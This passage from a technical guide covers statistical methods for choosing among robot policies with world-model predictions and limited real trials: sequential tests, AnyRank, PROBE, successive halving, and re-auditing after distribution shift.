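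Matching also requires the laboratory to recreate each real scene in the model. *X4Val* (2026) presents a method for cases where that is impossible. The method trains a network on a few real results and a lot of data from other sources, such as simulation, and uses the network's predictions to reduce the noise in the estimate from real trials.

### Comparing the finalists

A laboratory that checks the results after every trial, and stops as soon as one policy looks significantly better, will declare false winners too often, because the usual tests assume the number of trials was fixed in advance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a sequential test for comparing two robot policies that lets the evaluator stop early without increasing the error rate.

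The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies, and seven policies already make 21 pairs. The standard Bonferroni correction splits the permitted risk of error equally among the pairs, so a total risk of 10 percent leaves less than 0.5 percent per pair, and such strict tests take many trials. When AnyRank, the method of Badithela and colleagues, settles a pair, it passes that pair's share of the risk to the undecided pairs. It also directs new trials to the policies that are delaying the most promising comparisons.

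The evaluator can use a learned model to set each pair's starting share of the risk. Pairs that the model predicts to be far apart get larger shares, so they are settled early and their shares can go to harder pairs. The evaluator has to fix the starting shares before the first trial. The chance of any wrong ordering then stays below 10 percent however inaccurate the model's predictions are, provided that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions.

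On four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as Bonferroni to settle every pair, using starting shares from earlier real trials rather than a learned model. World-model predictions made little difference. For the six better RoboArena policies, where Ctrl-World's ranking was nearly useless (r = 0.05), AnyRank needed about as many trials with the predictions as without them. For folding a towel, where the world model's correlation was 0.89, it needed 195 trials with the predictions and 204 without. Most of the saving therefore comes from how AnyRank handles the real trials.

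Ariq and Ahmad tested a tournament that uses model rollouts to choose which policies to compare and the corrected gap to determine the winner. They compared it with successive halving, which doesn't use the model. Successive halving gives every policy a few real trials, drops the worse half and repeats. The table shows the average normalised regret.

| Real episodes | Walking, tournament | Walking, halving | Running, tournament | Running, halving |
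|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model only) | 0.069 | – | 0.0004 | – |
| 16 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.0031 | 0.0144 |
| 32 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.0031 | 0.0048 |
| 64 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

On the walking task, the model helped when real trials were scarce, but real trials alone did better with 64 episodes. On the running task, the model's ranking was so good that adding 16 or 32 real episodes made the choice slightly worse, probably because their noise introduced more error than they corrected. The researchers aimed to halve the number of real episodes, but the tournament did not achieve this on either task. Its confidence intervals were also too wide to be much use. With the largest budget, they were narrow enough to certify a winner in 13 percent of the running decisions and none of the walking ones.

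*Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for any set of options with noisy rewards. Its algorithm, PROBE, pairs each real trial with a predicted score that is easy to produce. It fits a line that predicts reward from score and uses only the part of the reward that the score doesn't explain. The variance of that part is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the reward, where ρ is the correlation between score and reward. The average score can be a completely wrong estimate of the average reward, as long as the evaluator knows the average score from many predictions.

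At the start, ρ is unknown. Overestimating it makes the remaining noise look too small, so the algorithm might discard the best option too soon. PROBE therefore begins with a calibration batch and uses a cautious upper limit on the remaining noise. It then runs in rounds, each twice as precise as the one before, and drops options that are clearly behind.

In simulations with eight options, PROBE needed more trials than a version without the scores when ρ was zero, but fewer once ρ reached about 0.4. A second experiment compared two pricing rules for car loans, with customers' responses simulated from real loan records. Without scores, the algorithm took 105,200 trials on average. It took 9 percent fewer with scores from GPT-5.5, whose correlations with the reward were about 0.3, and 61 percent fewer with scores from TabPFN, a model for tabular data, whose correlations were about 0.8. PROBE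 found the better rule in all 3,000 repetitions with each type of score.

Those totals are far more trials than a robot laboratory can run. The calibration batch alone takes 372 trials for each of the two rules under PROBE's formula. The method is better suited to online services with thousands of customers a day than to robot arms.

The laboratory should measure the chosen policy's success rate again with new trials, however the policy was chosen, because the optimiser's curse affects real trials too. If five finalists all have a true success rate of 70 percent and each gets 20 trials, the highest measured rate will average about 82 percent.

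### From the test result to a decision

After a ranking test, the laboratory can use the model to choose a policy and audit that choice, use the model only to shortlist policies, retrain the model, or rely on real trials alone. No fixed correlation threshold determines which action is right, because that depends on how much regret the laboratory can accept. The following steps assume that the test policies resemble the candidates and that the laboratory calculated agreement for the task it cares about.

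1. **Was the test large enough?** If the confidence interval for the agreement includes both zero and useful values, add policies to the test. If the decision can't wait, rely on real trials alone.
2. **Is regret at 1 acceptable?** If it is, even at the unfavourable end of its interval, choose the policy with the highest prediction and audit the choice. For a single decision, this means running the chosen policy alongside the current one on the robot. For repeated decisions, it means auditing a series of choices.
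3. **Is regret at some affordable k acceptable?** If so, use the model to shortlist k policies and compare them in real trials. Tang and Wiens proposed a similar two-stage selection for medical policies, with a cheap estimator for the shortlist and a more accurate, slower one for the final choice.
4. **Does the disagreement have a cause that the laboratory can repair?** If the model shows failed grasps as successes, for example, retrain it with recorded failures and repeat the test on new policies.
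5. **If none of these applies**, rely on real trials alone.

With 300 trials and a model good enough for shortlisting, the drawer laboratory could run the top five policies for 20 trials each, run the best two for 50 more each, and keep the last 100 trials for the winner. The success rate in those last 100 trials has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points and isn't inflated by the luck that helped the winner get selected.

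Without a useful model, splitting 300 trials evenly among fifty policies gives each only six. Successive halving uses the trials better, but the laboratory may do better still by first cutting the pool, for instance to one late checkpoint per training run.

If an optimiser produced the policy inside the model, a ranking test on other policies doesn't justify step 2. The laboratory should compare the new policy with its starting point in real trials, even if the model did well on every finished policy in the test.

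### When a passed test expires

A passed test applies to one trained model and one source of candidate policies. The result no longer applies after the model is retrained, after a change in how the policies are produced, or after any change to the tasks, cameras, judge or sampling settings that could alter the ranking.

Ma and Zhao calculate that if the candidates change so that a share β of their probability moves elsewhere, the failure rate for pools of size N can rise by up to N × β. For pools of 100, a 1 percent shift therefore makes the guarantee worthless in the worst case.

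Real deterioration was much slower in their experiments with neural network designs. They set value floors for twelve predictors, allowing up to 20 percent of choices to fall below each floor, and then mixed in more and more weak candidates. The failure rate first exceeded the limit at a shift of about 20 percent, when 22 percent of the choices for one floor fell below it. A new audit of 120 measurements brought the failure rate back within the limit in all 48 cases.

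A general correlation can stay stable despite such a change. When Ma and Zhao kept the same predictors but judged the designs on different image datasets, the predictors' rank correlation with the true results stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7. The change in objective wasn't visible in that figure, although the old floors no longer applied to the new scores. The laboratory can't observe β directly either, so it should repeat the audit with new real trials whenever something relevant changes.
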